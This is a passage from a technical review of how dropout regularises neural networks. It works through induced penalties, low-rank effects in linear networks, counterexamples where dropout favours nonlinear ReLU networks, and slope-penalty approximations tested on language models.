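| 2 and −2 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

Wager and colleagues found that the approximation tends to be too high for uncertain predictions and too low for very confident ones. On a task of separating two newsgroups using 22,000 features, it was accurate for most of training and slightly less accurate near the end.

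With a single term, the exact penalty levels off at ½ log 2, or about 0.35, as the weight grows, whereas a weight decay penalty would keep increasing. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (Helmbold and Long, 2014) determines when the dropout penalty in linear classification stays bounded, and shows that it can fall as a weight grows.

Because of the factor x_j², a weight adds no penalty on examples where its feature is absent. Dropout should therefore suit features that are rare but informative, such as unusual words in a document. Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 informative features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. With 75 training examples, dropout correctly classified 73% of the test examples that had an active informative feature, against 66% for weight decay. Over all test examples, the accuracies were 55% and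 53%. Wager and colleagues designed the simulation to favour dropout, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common such cases are.

### Equal contributions and low rank

A linear network with one hidden layer computes Mx, where M = W₂W₁ is the product of its two weight matrices. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, and dropout on the hidden layer penalises these pairs differently.

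Let v_j be the incoming weights of hidden unit j, w_j its outgoing weights, and λ = q/(1 − q). Mianjy and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with a mean square of 1. The average squared output of a unit is then |v_j|², and the last-layer formula becomes

induced penalty = λ Σ_j |w_j|² |v_j|²

They prove that at the best solution, |w_j||v_j| is the same for every unit, and they call such a network *equalised*. For r hidden units, the penalty is then

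smallest penalty for a given M = (λ/r) × (nuclear norm of M)²

The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A 2 × 2 matrix maps the unit circle to an ellipse, and the matrix's singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's two axes. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. If the rank is 1, the ellipse collapses to a line segment and all outputs lie along one direction.

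For example, suppose that M has 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the network outputs 3x₁ and x₂. The singular values of M are 3 and 1, so its nuclear norm is 4. With two hidden units and q = 1/2, we could use one unit for each input, which gives a penalty of 3² + 1² = 10. If we instead give the units the incoming weights (√3, 1)/√2 and (√3, −1)/√2, and the same outgoing weights, the network still computes M, but each unit adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the penalty. The total is then 8, which is the square of the nuclear norm divided by the number of hidden units, 4²/2.

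The nuclear norm also favours some functions over others. These three matrices have the same sum of squared entries, so ridge regression would penalise them equally:

| Outputs | Singular values | Sum of squared entries | Smallest dropout penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16x₁ and 0 | 3.16 and 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 3x₁ and x₂ | 3 and 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2.24x₁ and 2.24x₂ | 2.24 and 2.24 | 10 | 10 |

If the targets are 3x₁ and x₂, minimising the loss plus the penalty from dropout on the hidden layer gives outputs of 2x₁ and 0. The penalty subtracts 1 from both singular values, which removes the weaker direction. Dropout on the inputs would instead halve both, giving 1.5x₁ and 0.5x₂, and keep the rank at 2. So ordinary dropout can reduce the number of effective parameters without making anything more linear. Mianjy and colleagues trained linear networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden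 units. Training with dropout converged to the predicted optimum, and the hidden units quickly became equalised.

Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues had derived the same penalty in *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization* (2017), for approximating a data matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. They noticed that the penalty weakens as the number of units grows, as the other penalties on the last hidden layer do. In the example above, the smallest penalty falls from 8 with two units to 0.16 with 100.

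To prevent this, Cavazza and colleagues increase λ in proportion to the number of units. If q = 1/2 is right for two units, 100 units need λ = 50, or a dropout rate of about 98%. They tested this on a noisy 100 × 100 matrix with an underlying rank of 10. A fixed q of 0.1 had little effect on the rank of the solution, but the adjusted rate recovered the correct rank. The low-rank effect at ordinary dropout rates may therefore be weak in wide networks.

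### Deeper linear networks

Mianjy and Arora extend the analysis to any number of hidden layers. The penalty then has a term for every combination of layers, because the random factors multiply along each path. For a chain with one unit per layer that multiplies its input by m, with q = 1/2 and inputs whose mean square is 1, the penalty rises from m² with one hidden layer to 3m² with two and 7m² with three.

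The term that involves all the layers is called the *path penalty*. For uncorrelated inputs with a mean square of 1, it is the sum, over every path from input to output, of the product of the squared weights along that path, multiplied by a power of λ. With one hidden layer, this term is the whole penalty.

Mianjy and Arora then ask how small the total penalty can be for a given M. This minimum can be a complicated function of M, so they study its *convex envelope*, the largest convex function that never exceeds it. For the same kind of inputs, they prove that the envelope is ν times the squared nuclear norm of M. With k hidden layers of d units each, ν = (1 + λ/d)^k − 1. The minimum equals the envelope whenever an equalised network can compute M. Such a network always exists with one hidden layer, but they leave open whether one always exists for deeper networks with several outputs.

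### When dropout only rescales the predictions

The result is very different if the network has only one output. M is then a single row with one singular value, so there are no weaker directions to remove. For any inputs, the smallest penalty is ν times the mean squared output, and minimising the loss plus this penalty gives

prediction = (least-squares prediction) / (1 + ν)

With one hidden layer of 100 units and q = 1/2, ν is 0.01, so dropout shrinks every prediction by about 1%. This doesn't change any classifications if the sign of the output decides between two classes.

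Mianjy and Arora present this as a connection between dropout and ridge regression, but Arora and colleagues argue that a mere rescaling isn't useful. In the 2021 version of their paper, they conclude that dropout doesn't usefully control the capacity of linear networks with one hidden layer unless the inputs are suitably uncorrelated and equal in variance. That general statement seems too strong. The argument in their 2020 version covers networks with one output, and with several outputs, by Mianjy and Arora's theorem, dropout still favours low rank when the inputs are correlated.

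### Matrix completion

Arora and colleagues find that dropout is useful in matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix. The model gives each user and each film a list of d numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Dropout removes random positions from both lists. Each prediction is a single number, but the same lists are used for many ratings, so M is the whole table of ratings and its rank matters. The induced penalty is a version of the squared nuclear norm that gives more weight to users and films with more ratings.

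If the model instead had a separate coefficient for every entry of the table, dropout would only penalise the squared entries. This would shrink the known ratings without helping to predict the missing ones.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens, a dataset of 10 million film ratings. The table shows the root-mean-square error on the test ratings.

| d | No dropout, end of training | No dropout, best point | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.4 |
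|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.785 | 0.799 | 0.819 |
| 110 | 0.843 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.781 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| 190 | 0.847 | 0.784 | 0.807 | 0.788 | 0.777 | 0.772 |

The "best point" column unfairly favours training without dropout, because it uses the test ratings to choose the stopping point. Even so, dropout at the best rate did better for every d. The best rate rose from 0.1 at d = 30 to 0.4 at d = 190, as expected if the penalty's strength depends on λ/d. These gains can't come from a penalty on nonlinear activation functions, because the model has none.

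### What a ReLU changes

In a linear network with one output, training can equalise the hidden units' contributions to the output without changing the function. The remaining penalty depends only on the size of the output. ReLU units are active on different inputs, so training can't redistribute their contributions as freely.

One example is a network with one input, no biases and an even number r of hidden ReLUs, where the input is 1 or −1 equally often. The dropout penalty for computing x is smallest when half the units handle positive inputs and half handle negative ones, which gives 2λ/r. The absolute value of x has the same smallest penalty and the same mean squared output of 1. The function max(0, x) can use all r units for positive inputs, so its smallest penalty is λ/(2r). Its mean squared output is 1/2, so its penalty relative to mean squared output is half that of the other two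 functions.

Dropout therefore no longer shrinks all functions by the same factor, but the penalty is the same for the linear function x and the nonlinear function |x|.

Arora and colleagues prove that their capacity bound for ReLU networks is nearly tight by reducing the problem to a linear one, so the bound doesn't show a special benefit from nonlinearity. In their MNIST experiments, higher dropout rates reduced the gap between training and test performance at every width, but the experiments didn't include linear networks for comparison.

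### Randomness that the averaged loss leaves out

All the penalties above come from averaging the loss over the noise. Clara and colleagues instead follow the weights through training, using linear regression with a fixed learning rate and a new mask at each step. Averaged over the masks, the weights quickly approach the solution of the penalised regression, but in any single run they usually keep fluctuating around it.

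The earlier model with two equal inputs shows why. The penalised solution gives both inputs a weight of 1/3. With q = 1/2, surviving inputs are doubled, so if the target is 1, the output is 4/3 when both inputs survive and 2/3 when only one does. Training lowers both weights in the first case and raises the surviving input's weight in the second. These changes cancel on average, but individual steps still move the weights.

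The extra variance disappears if the features are orthogonal, because dropping one feature then doesn't affect the update for another. Clara and colleagues prove that it persists if every feature overlaps with at least one other and no feature is an exact combination of the rest. When the learning rate is small enough, the extra variance is at most proportional to it. Their analysis uses the whole training set at each step. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) covers the case where the data in each step are random as well as the dropout. Wei and colleagues had already observed an effect of update noise in deep networks, where it is harder to analyse.

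Averaging the weights over all the steps so far removes the fluctuations. Clara and colleagues prove that this running average converges to the penalised solution, though more slowly than the average over masks.

A simplified form of dropout computes the gradient with all the features present and uses the mask only to choose which weights to update. If the least-squares solution is unique, this version converges to it, with no penalty and no lasting fluctuations. Randomly skipping updates therefore doesn't regularise linear regression, and the penalty arises only when the noise also changes the predictions.

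## Examples in which dropout favours a nonlinear network

Dropout changes what linear networks learn, so its penalty can't be only on nonlinearity. Helmbold and Long give examples in which a nonlinear network has a lower averaged loss than any linear one. These examples count against a general rule that dropout penalises nonlinearity, even as one effect among several. They use ReLUs, the squared loss, and dropout on both the inputs and the hidden units. Some of the examples differ between the preprint and the 2018 journal version.

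### A penalty below zero

The simplest example uses one fixed set of weights, that of the earlier network with two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and six weights of 1. The input is now (1, −1), the target is 8 and q = 1/2. Without noise, both pre-activations are 0, so the network outputs 0 and its loss is 64.

With dropout, the output can be positive only if the first input survives and the second doesn't, which has probability 1/4. Each hidden unit then outputs 2, which dropout doubles to 4 if the unit survives. The network therefore outputs 8 with probability 1/16, 4 with probability 2/16, and 0 otherwise. The averaged loss is

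(1/16) × 0 + (2/16) × 16 + (13/16) × 64 = 54

so the induced penalty is −10. The average output is 1 and the test-time output is 0, so the inference gap is 1. The variance adds 5 to the penalty, the cross term adds 2 × (0 − 8) × 1 = −16, and the squared gap adds 1.

The noise helps because the ReLUs respond to it unevenly. Losing the negative input raises the output, but losing the positive one can't push it below zero, so the average moves up towards the target. In the linear network with the same weights, these changes cancel, so the average output stays at 0. Dropout only adds a variance of 12, which raises the loss from 64 to 76.

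For a general target y, the penalty on the ReLU network is 6 − 2y, so it is negative only if y is above 3. In the preprint, Helmbold and Long show that the penalty on an example depends on the target exactly when the inference gap is nonzero. They also prove that the penalty can be negative only if at least one weight, input or bias is negative.

The penalty needn't grow with the dropout rate either. In this example it is −5.3 at q = 0.2, −10 at q = 0.5, −2.2 at q = 0.7 and +22.4 at q = 0.8.

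A negative penalty doesn't mean that training would choose these weights. An output bias of 8 with all weights at zero would fit this example perfectly, with or without dropout. To find out what dropout favours, we have to compare the lowest averaged losses that different kinds of network can reach.

### One data point with two equal inputs

The preprint makes such a comparison for a single data point. Both inputs have the same value, which we can set to 1, and the target is 1. The network has one hidden layer of K units and no biases.

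If both inputs disappear, every network without biases outputs 0 and has a loss of 1, so this case doesn't affect the comparison. In the other three cases, the ideal output is 1. Suppose a linear network outputs a on average when only the first input survives, and b when only the second does. It must then output a + b on average when both survive. These three numbers can't all equal 1. Even without the variance from the hidden units, the averaged loss is at least

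(1 − q)² (a + b − 1)² + q(1 − q)(a − 1)² + q(1 − q)(b − 1)²

This is smallest when a = b = 1/(2 − q), which gives

floor for linear networks = q(1 − q)² / (2 − q)

At q = 1/2, the best compromise is an output of 2/3 with one input and 4/3 with both, the same as in linear regression with two equal inputs. The floor is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

A ReLU network can avoid the compromise by using some units only when an input is missing. Helmbold and Long divide the hidden units into three equal groups, with M = 3(1 − q)/(2K) and all output weights equal to 1.

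| Group | Weight from input 1 | Weight from input 2 | When its units are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | M | −2M | only input 1 survives |
| B | −2M | M | only input 2 survives |
| C | M | M | at least one input survives |

With both inputs present, the negative weights switch off groups A and B, and group C supplies an average output of 1. If one input disappears, group C supplies only 1/2, but group A or B switches on and supplies the rest. The average output is therefore 1 in all three cases, and the only remaining cost is the variance from dropping hidden units. The formula for the last hidden layer gives

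cost of the nonlinear network = 3q/K

With q = 1/2 and K = 30, this is 0.05, below the linear floor of 0.083. The nonlinear network is guaranteed to have a lower loss than any linear network if K exceeds 3(2 − q)/(1 − q)², which is 18 at q = 1/2 and about 8.4 at q = 0.2. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the floor leaves out the variance that hidden dropout adds to a linear network. With q = 1/2 and K = 30, the best linear network has a loss of about 0.105.

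If we add back the case with no inputs, which costs 0.25, the full decomposition is as follows.

| Network, K = 30, q = 1/2 | Loss without noise | Variance | Cross term | Squared gap | Averaged loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear network | 0.1259 | 0.2289 | 0 | 0 | 0.3548 |
| Three groups of ReLUs | 0.2500 | 0.2375 | −0.2500 | 0.0625 | 0.3000 |

The two networks have similar variances. Dropout favours the nonlinear one because its inference gap makes the cross term negative. If dropout always penalised this gap, it would favour the other network.

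Helmbold and Long state their theorem in terms of the signs of the weights. If K exceeds the threshold, every set of weights that minimises the averaged loss includes negative weights, even though the target and both inputs are positive. The proof relies on the outputs being additive, which holds for ReLU networks with non-negative weights and for all linear networks.

The example depends on leaving out biases. With an output bias of 1, a network could ignore its inputs and fit the single data point with zero loss.

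### Allowing biases and more data

The journal version allows biases and adds a second data point, with inputs (0, 0) and a target of 0, so that a constant output can no longer fit the data. For q = 1/2, Helmbold and Long prove that the averaged loss is at least 1/8 if all weights are non-negative. The same proof covers linear networks with biases.

The nonlinear network consists of many copies of a pair of units:

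- unit 1 outputs max(0, x₁)
- unit 2 outputs max(0, x₂ − x₁)

If dropout removes the first input, unit 2 supplies the output instead of unit 1. Dropout doubles the surviving inputs, so the two units' outputs add up to 2 whenever at least one input survives. With an output bias of 1/5 and suitable output weights, the network outputs 1 on average. As the number of copies grows, the variance from hidden dropout approaches zero and the averaged loss approaches 1/10. With one hidden layer, 20 hidden units are enough to bring this loss below 1/8.

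Fitting the noisy data requires diminishing returns, meaning that a second input adds little once the first is present. A ReLU network with non-negative weights cannot provide this kind of nonlinearity, because adding an input raises its output by at least as much when the other input is present as when it is absent. Negative weights make it possible.

The pair of units also shows that the identity gap can grow without changing the averaged loss under dropout. If we change unit 2 to max(0, x₂ − wx₁), for any w ≥ 1, its output for each mask and data point is the same as before, so the averaged loss doesn't change. At w = 1, the test-time network agrees with the linear network with the same weights on both data points. At w = 11, the test-time network still outputs 0.6 on (1, 1), but the linear network outputs −3.4, so the identity gap is 4. Drop-Activation, which leaves the inputs unchanged,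 would penalise the larger gap, so these examples don't contradict the result for that method.

The nonlinear network's advantage grows with the number of redundant inputs. Helmbold and Long also analyse K inputs that are either all 0, with a target of 0, or all 1, with a target of 1. In the nonlinear network for this case, hidden unit i subtracts all the earlier inputs from input i, so only the first surviving input affects the output. They prove that if K is above 18 and the hidden layers are wide enough, every minimiser of the averaged loss has at least one negative weight.

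For linear networks, we can calculate the minimum directly. If we ignore hidden dropout, it is 1/(2(K + 2)) at q = 1/2, whereas a wide version of the nonlinear network reaches 1/(2(2^K + 1)). Every dropped input degrades the linear network's output, but the nonlinear network fails only if all K inputs are dropped at once.

| Inputs | Linear: averaged loss | Linear: loss without noise | Nonlinear: averaged loss | Nonlinear: loss without noise |
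|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.112 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.007 | 0.0005 | 0.125 |

The result extends beyond two data points. Suppose half the probability is on the all-zero input, with a target of 0, and the rest is spread over inputs in which exactly two of the K features are 1, with a target of 1. A linear function, half the sum of the features, fits these data perfectly. With dropout, however, the floor of 1/8 still applies to linear networks, while a single wide nonlinear network gets close to 1/10.

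The data in these examples are very simple. The effect also depends on dropping inputs, since dropout on a single hidden layer creates no inference gap. In deeper networks, dropout on an early hidden layer could act like dropout on the inputs. Helmbold and Long suspect that dropout is less effective when a layer with few active units feeds into a wider one, because the wider layer may use part of its capacity to compensate for the noise.

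### Worse predictions without the noise

In all three rows of the table, dropout favours the nonlinear network even though the linear one predicts better without the noise. With ten inputs, the nonlinear network outputs about 1 during training but about 0.5 at test time. This is because its output depends on one surviving input, which dropout doubles only during training.

More generally, in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and no biases, dropout multiplies the inputs by 1/(1 − q) when it drops none of them, so the average output is then 1/(1 − q) times the test-time output. If that average is 1, the test-time output is 1 − q. In the preprint, Helmbold and Long use this to prove that in the single-point example, the test-time loss of any dropout minimiser is at most about q² when K is large. They present this bound as a success for dropout because it holds however small the inputs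 are, whereas weight decay of a fixed strength sets all the weights to zero if the inputs are small enough.

Biases in the hidden layer can remove the problem. The function max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 on the data point (1, 1), with or without noise, unless dropout removes both inputs. In the limit of many copies, a network built from this function also has an averaged loss of 1/10, but its loss without noise is only 0.02. At any finite width, dropout on the hidden layer favours the earlier design, because this one subtracts large activations from each other, which gives it a higher variance.

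In *Universal Approximation in Dropout Neural Networks*, Manita, Peletier and colleagues (2020) prove that large enough dropout networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, despite the noise. One of their constructions works with random masks but fails completely when each mask is replaced by its mean. Another works in both cases, by replacing each connection with many parallel copies that have independent noise. Copying doesn't help in the same way when dropout removes an input, because every copy then loses that input at once. Manita and colleagues point out that their theorem shows only that good networks exist, not that training finds them.

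### Negative weights in trained networks

The proofs compare minimum values of the averaged loss, so they don't show what gradient descent finds. Chizat and colleagues' analysis of wide networks suggests that the induced penalty has little influence at practical learning rates, but they consider dropout only on the hidden units. Noise on the inputs doesn't average away as the hidden layer gets wider, so their result doesn't rule out the effect in these examples.

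Helmbold and Long tested whether training produces negative weights, using networks with six inputs and 12 hidden units. The training set had three copies of the all-zero input, with a target of 0, and three inputs that each had a different pair of features set to 1, with a target of 1. Setting every weight to about 0.2 fits these data exactly. They trained ten networks with dropout at q = 1/2 and ten with weight decay, all starting from noisy versions of that solution. They then repeated this from noisy versions of the design in which later units subtract earlier inputs. Each row of the table covers the 840 weights of ten networks.

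| Starting point | Weights | Negative weights | Weights below −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights similar | Before training | 76 | 0 |
| | After weight decay | 7 | 0 |
| | After dropout | 82 | 70 |
| Units that subtract earlier inputs | Before training | 204 | 170 |
| | After weight decay | 111 | 0 |
| | After dropout | 303 | 184 |

The number of negative weights hardly changed when dropout training started from similar weights, but the existing ones grew much larger in magnitude. Training can therefore move towards the kind of solution the theory predicts, even when it starts close to a linear one. Helmbold and Long didn't measure how nonlinear the trained networks were, and a network with negative weights can still be linear.

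Helmbold and Long disagree with Arora and colleagues over co-adaptation, specifically about how to interpret these negative weights, but this does not affect the comparison between linear and nonlinear networks.

### Interactions between inputs

Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*. An interaction is an effect that depends on several inputs together, as in x₁x₂. They argue that dropout discourages interactions, especially those among many inputs, because the probability that all k inputs survive is only (1 − q)^k.

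These examples use masks that don't rescale the surviving inputs. If each input is kept independently with probability q, the average of a product of k inputs shrinks by a factor of q^k. With rescaling, the average stays the same but the variance grows with k. At q = 1/2, the variance is 1, 3 and 15 times the squared product for k = 1, 2 and 4. Either way, the noise affects a product of many inputs more than a single input.

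In one experiment, Lengerich and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on 1,500 examples with 25 random inputs and random targets, so any effect the networks learned was spurious. Higher dropout rates reduced these effects, especially interactions of many inputs. In another experiment, they gave a document classification task an extra class that could be recognised only from k new features together. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3, as one would expect if dropout makes interactions harder to learn.

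Helmbold and Long's nonlinear networks rely on an interaction, in which the effect of one input depends on whether another is present. Their results probably differ from those of Lengerich and colleagues because of the data. In the examples with two inputs, both inputs always have the same value, so a network can use one to replace the other. In Lengerich and colleagues' experiments with random inputs, the inputs are independent, so none contains information about a missing one. Inputs in real data are usually neither identical nor independent. Neighbouring pixels, for instance, are strongly correlated, so the counterexamples may be less artificial than they look.

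A preference for fewer interactions isn't a preference for linearity either. The function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) has no interactions but is clearly nonlinear.

### Growth with depth

Helmbold and Long also show that the dropout penalty can grow exponentially with depth while the weight decay penalty grows only linearly. In their example, all inputs are 1, all weights are equal and positive, and there are no biases. For K inputs, n units in each hidden layer, d layers of weights and an output of y, the penalty at q = 1/2 is

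y² × ((1 + 1/K)(1 + 1/n)^(d−1) − 1)

The table shows the case with two inputs, two units per hidden layer and all weights equal to 1.

| Layers of weights | Output | Sum of squared weights | Dropout penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 152 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 1,040 |

Deep networks can produce large outputs from small weights, and dropout penalises the outputs. All the weights and inputs here are positive, so every ReLU acts as the identity and the linear network with the same weights has exactly the same penalty. Nonlinearity therefore does not explain why the penalty grows with depth. Much of the growth comes from the larger output. With 100 inputs and 100 units per hidden layer, the penalty is only 0.02 times the squared output for two layers of weights and 0.22 times for 20.

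Depth causes a further problem in very narrow networks, linear or nonlinear, because dropout may remove every unit in some layer and cut off the output from the input. In a network with L hidden layers of n units, the probability that the output stays connected is (1 − q^n)^L. At q = 1/2 and L = 10, it is about 6% for two units per layer and 99% for ten. Devlin and Sanders (2025), in *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective*, show that as depth increases, this probability tends to zero if the width grows more slowly than the logarithm of the depth, and to one if it grows faster. They prove that such cuts can break training in deep networks without biases, but leave open whether this matters at practical sizes.

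## Slope and curvature: the penalty in deep networks

The exact formula for the induced penalty holds for any network, but in a deep network it is hard to see what makes its terms large. If the noise is small, we can approximate the terms using the slopes and curvature of the test-time network. The approximation separates a penalty on steepness from a term that depends on nonlinearity.

### Expanding the loss to second order

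Suppose noise adds an independent δ_j, with mean 0 and variance s_j², to the output h_j of each unit in one hidden layer. The later layers turn the hidden layer into a single output F, which has a loss ℓ. Let d_j be the slope (first derivative) of F with respect to h_j, and c_j the curvature (second derivative). The approximation takes three steps.

1. Expand the loss in powers of the noise, and keep the terms up to second order.
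2. Average over the noise. The first-order terms vanish because each δ_j has mean 0, and the products of different units' noise vanish because the δ_j are independent. This leaves ½ Σ_j s_j² times the second derivative of the loss with respect to h_j.
3. Apply the chain rule. That second derivative equals ℓ″d_j² + ℓ′c_j, where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output.

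The result is

induced penalty ≈ ½ ℓ″ Σ_j s_j² d_j² + ½ ℓ′ Σ_j s_j² c_j

The first part is the slope term and the second is the curvature term. For the squared loss, ℓ″ = 2 and ℓ′ = 2(F − y), so

induced penalty ≈ Σ_j s_j² d_j² + (F − y) Σ_j s_j² c_j

Here the slope term approximates the variance in the exact formula, and the curvature term approximates the cross term 2(F − y)g. The squared gap g² is missing because it is fourth order in the noise.

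For dropout, s_j² is q/(1 − q) times h_j². In the last hidden layer, the slopes are the outgoing weights and the curvature is zero, so the approximation reduces to the exact penalty on size.

Replacing the later layers by their tangent, a linear function, would not change the slope term, so only the curvature term depends on their nonlinearity. The table compares a steep line with a gently curved function for one hidden unit with h = 1, noise variance 0.01 and squared loss.

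| Function | Output minus target | Slope term | Curvature term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10h | any | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h²/2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| h²/2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| h²/2 | −0.5 | 0.01 | −0.005 | 0.005 |

The line is linear, but its penalty is about 100 times that of the curve. Like the cross term it approximates, the curvature term raises the curve's penalty if the output is above the target and lowers it if the output is below. If the output is below the target by more than 1, the curve's total penalty is negative.

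With the squared loss, the curvature term shrinks as the fit improves, but the slope term doesn't. With cross-entropy, both terms shrink together as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. For two classes, if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, ℓ′ is −0.01 and ℓ″ is 0.0099. A good fit therefore doesn't by itself make the curvature term small compared with the slope term.

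With several outputs, the slopes form the Jacobian matrix J, which has a row for each output and a column for each hidden unit. The slope term becomes half the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of JᵀHJS, where H holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs and S is the diagonal matrix of noise variances. The slope term is never negative for the squared loss or cross-entropy.

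### Kinks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its curvature with respect to its hidden units is zero almost everywhere. The expansion uses only derivatives at the noise-free point, so a nearby kink doesn't affect it. For instance, the earlier ReLU with a bias of −1.5 has a pre-activation of −0.5, where its slope is also zero, so the expansion gives a penalty of zero. But with dropout on its input and a target of 0, the true penalty is 0.125.

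*Towards Robust Time Series Learning via Capacity-Centric Modulation* (2026) bounds the error of this expansion for dropout on one hidden layer. The error is at most K/6 times the average cubed length of the noise vector, where K is an upper bound on how quickly the second derivatives of the loss change between the noise-free point and each masked one. The slope jumps at a kink, so no finite K exists and the bound doesn't apply.

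*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) describes the second derivative of a ReLU as an infinitely narrow spike at zero and approaches it through the smooth function zΦ(βz), which is GELU at β = 1 and gets closer to the ReLU as β grows. The function's curvature at zero is 0.8 for β = 1 and 8 for β = 10. At a pre-activation of −0.5, it is 0.62 for β = 1 but practically zero for β = 10. The curvature always integrates to 1, so a larger β only concentrates it around zero.

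That area matters even when the noise is very weak. If we add Gaussian noise of variance s² to a ReLU's pre-activation, the inference gap averaged over many examples is about ½s² times the density of pre-activations at zero. For standard normal pre-activations and s² = 0.01, this gives 0.002. As the noise shrinks, fewer examples lie close enough to the kink to be affected, but the average gap falls only in proportion to s², like the slope term. So kinks can matter as much as smooth curvature, although a formula that uses the derivatives at each example will almost always miss them.

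### Bishop's argument for dropping the curvature term

In 1995, Bishop studied small noise added to a network's inputs, a case for which Webb had already derived both terms. (Bishop's paper prints the curvature term with an extra factor of ½, which doesn't affect the argument.) Bishop considered the full expression unsuitable as a training objective because the curvature term has no lower bound. He then showed that this term is negligible at the minimum.

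Without noise, the best output for each input is the average of the targets that occur with it. Adding noise of variance η² to the inputs moves the best output by an amount proportional to η², so the average difference between output and target at the minimum is also proportional to η². The curvature term multiplies this difference by η², so it is of order η⁴, while the slope term is of order η².

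Errors can cancel in the curvature term even when each one is large. If the same input has a target of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, the best output is 0.5. The errors are then 0.5 and −0.5, and their contributions to the term sum to zero.

The argument assumes small noise, a very large data set, and a network flexible enough to produce the average target for every input. Dropout noise isn't small, and in a finite training set an input may occur only once, leaving no other examples to cancel its error. The argument also applies only at the minimum, and errors can be large before training reaches it.

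*Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) gives a related result for derivatives with respect to the weights, rather than the hidden units, in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and squared loss. As long as no unit crosses its kink, the difference between the full matrix of second derivatives and the part that comes from slopes is bounded by the average product of the error and the size of the input. At zero loss the two matrices are identical. In an experiment, their largest eigenvalues, which measure the loss's curvature in its most curved direction, were still close after 100 updates. But noise perturbs many directions at once, and agreement in one direction doesn't show that the averages over those directions agree.

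### Replacing dropout with a slope penalty

In 2020, Wei and colleagues applied the expansion to dropout in deep networks and tested it on language models. They left out the curvature term because it can be negative and had seemed less important in earlier experiments. For dropout on several layers, they added up the layers' slope terms, since the masks are independent.

Their paper has a sign error in its definition of the noise. Dropout multiplies a unit's output by 1 + η, where η is −1 with probability q. The paper gives the other value of η as q/(q − 1), but it should be q/(1 − q) so that the noise averages to zero. The same error appears in the penalty's coefficient and would make the coefficient negative.

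Dropout changes each unit by an amount comparable to its own output, so a small-noise approximation may seem doubtful. Wei and colleagues argue that the next layer sums many units, so their noise partly cancels. If 100 units each output 1 and all the weights are 1, the sum is 100, and dropout at q = 1/2 gives it a standard deviation of only 10. But if the weights have mixed signs, the sum could be around 10, and the noise would be about as large as the sum.

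They also checked the approximation on an LSTM trained with dropout at q = 1/2 on Penn Treebank. Averaged over the training set, the induced penalty was 0.053 and exceeded the slope term by 0.009. The slope term accounted for about 83% of the average penalty, although errors of opposite sign on different examples may have cancelled.

For cross-entropy, the diagonal of the matrix H gives each possible next word a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the word's predicted probability. Wager and colleagues found the same factor in logistic regression. It makes the penalty strongest for words whose predicted probability is far from both 0 and 1.

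Computing the penalty exactly would be too slow with a large vocabulary, so Wei and colleagues estimate it. They draw a word from the model's predicted distribution and compute the derivative of the loss for that word with respect to each hidden unit. They then multiply each derivative by the unit's output, square the results and add them up. Averaged over draws, this sum equals the slope term.

The penalty alone leaves out the random fluctuations in dropout's gradient steps. Wei and colleagues imitate these by adding random noise to the gradient. They derive the noise from the first-order terms of the expansion, which vanish from the averaged loss but still affect individual steps. The table lists the best validation perplexity (lower is better) of LSTMs on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. The dropout rate is 0.4.

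| Training method | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 122.16 | 144.12 |
| Weight decay, tuned | 112.04 | 137.50 |
| Slope penalty alone | 84.52 | 92.26 |
| Slope penalty and gradient noise | 72.99 | 84.57 |
| Dropout | 73.76 | 90.97 |

On Penn Treebank, the slope penalty alone achieved about 78% of dropout's improvement over no regularisation, and adding the gradient noise made up the rest. On WikiText-2 the combination clearly beat dropout, so it is an effective replacement but does not reproduce dropout exactly. Each step also takes seven to eight times as long as with dropout.

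### The weighting by the loss

Wei and colleagues also tried the penalty without H, so that it weighted the slopes of all outputs equally. Even after they thoroughly tuned its strength, the best perplexity on Penn Treebank was 108.76, hardly better than with weight decay. The penalty therefore has to concentrate on the outputs that affect the loss, because making the network's outputs less sensitive to noise isn't enough.

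This result is also a problem for explanations based only on the shape of the network's function. Measures of nonlinearity such as the identity gap or the curvature of the outputs don't take into account which words are plausible. Nonlinearity could still play some part, but here even the right kind of slope penalty failed without the right weighting.

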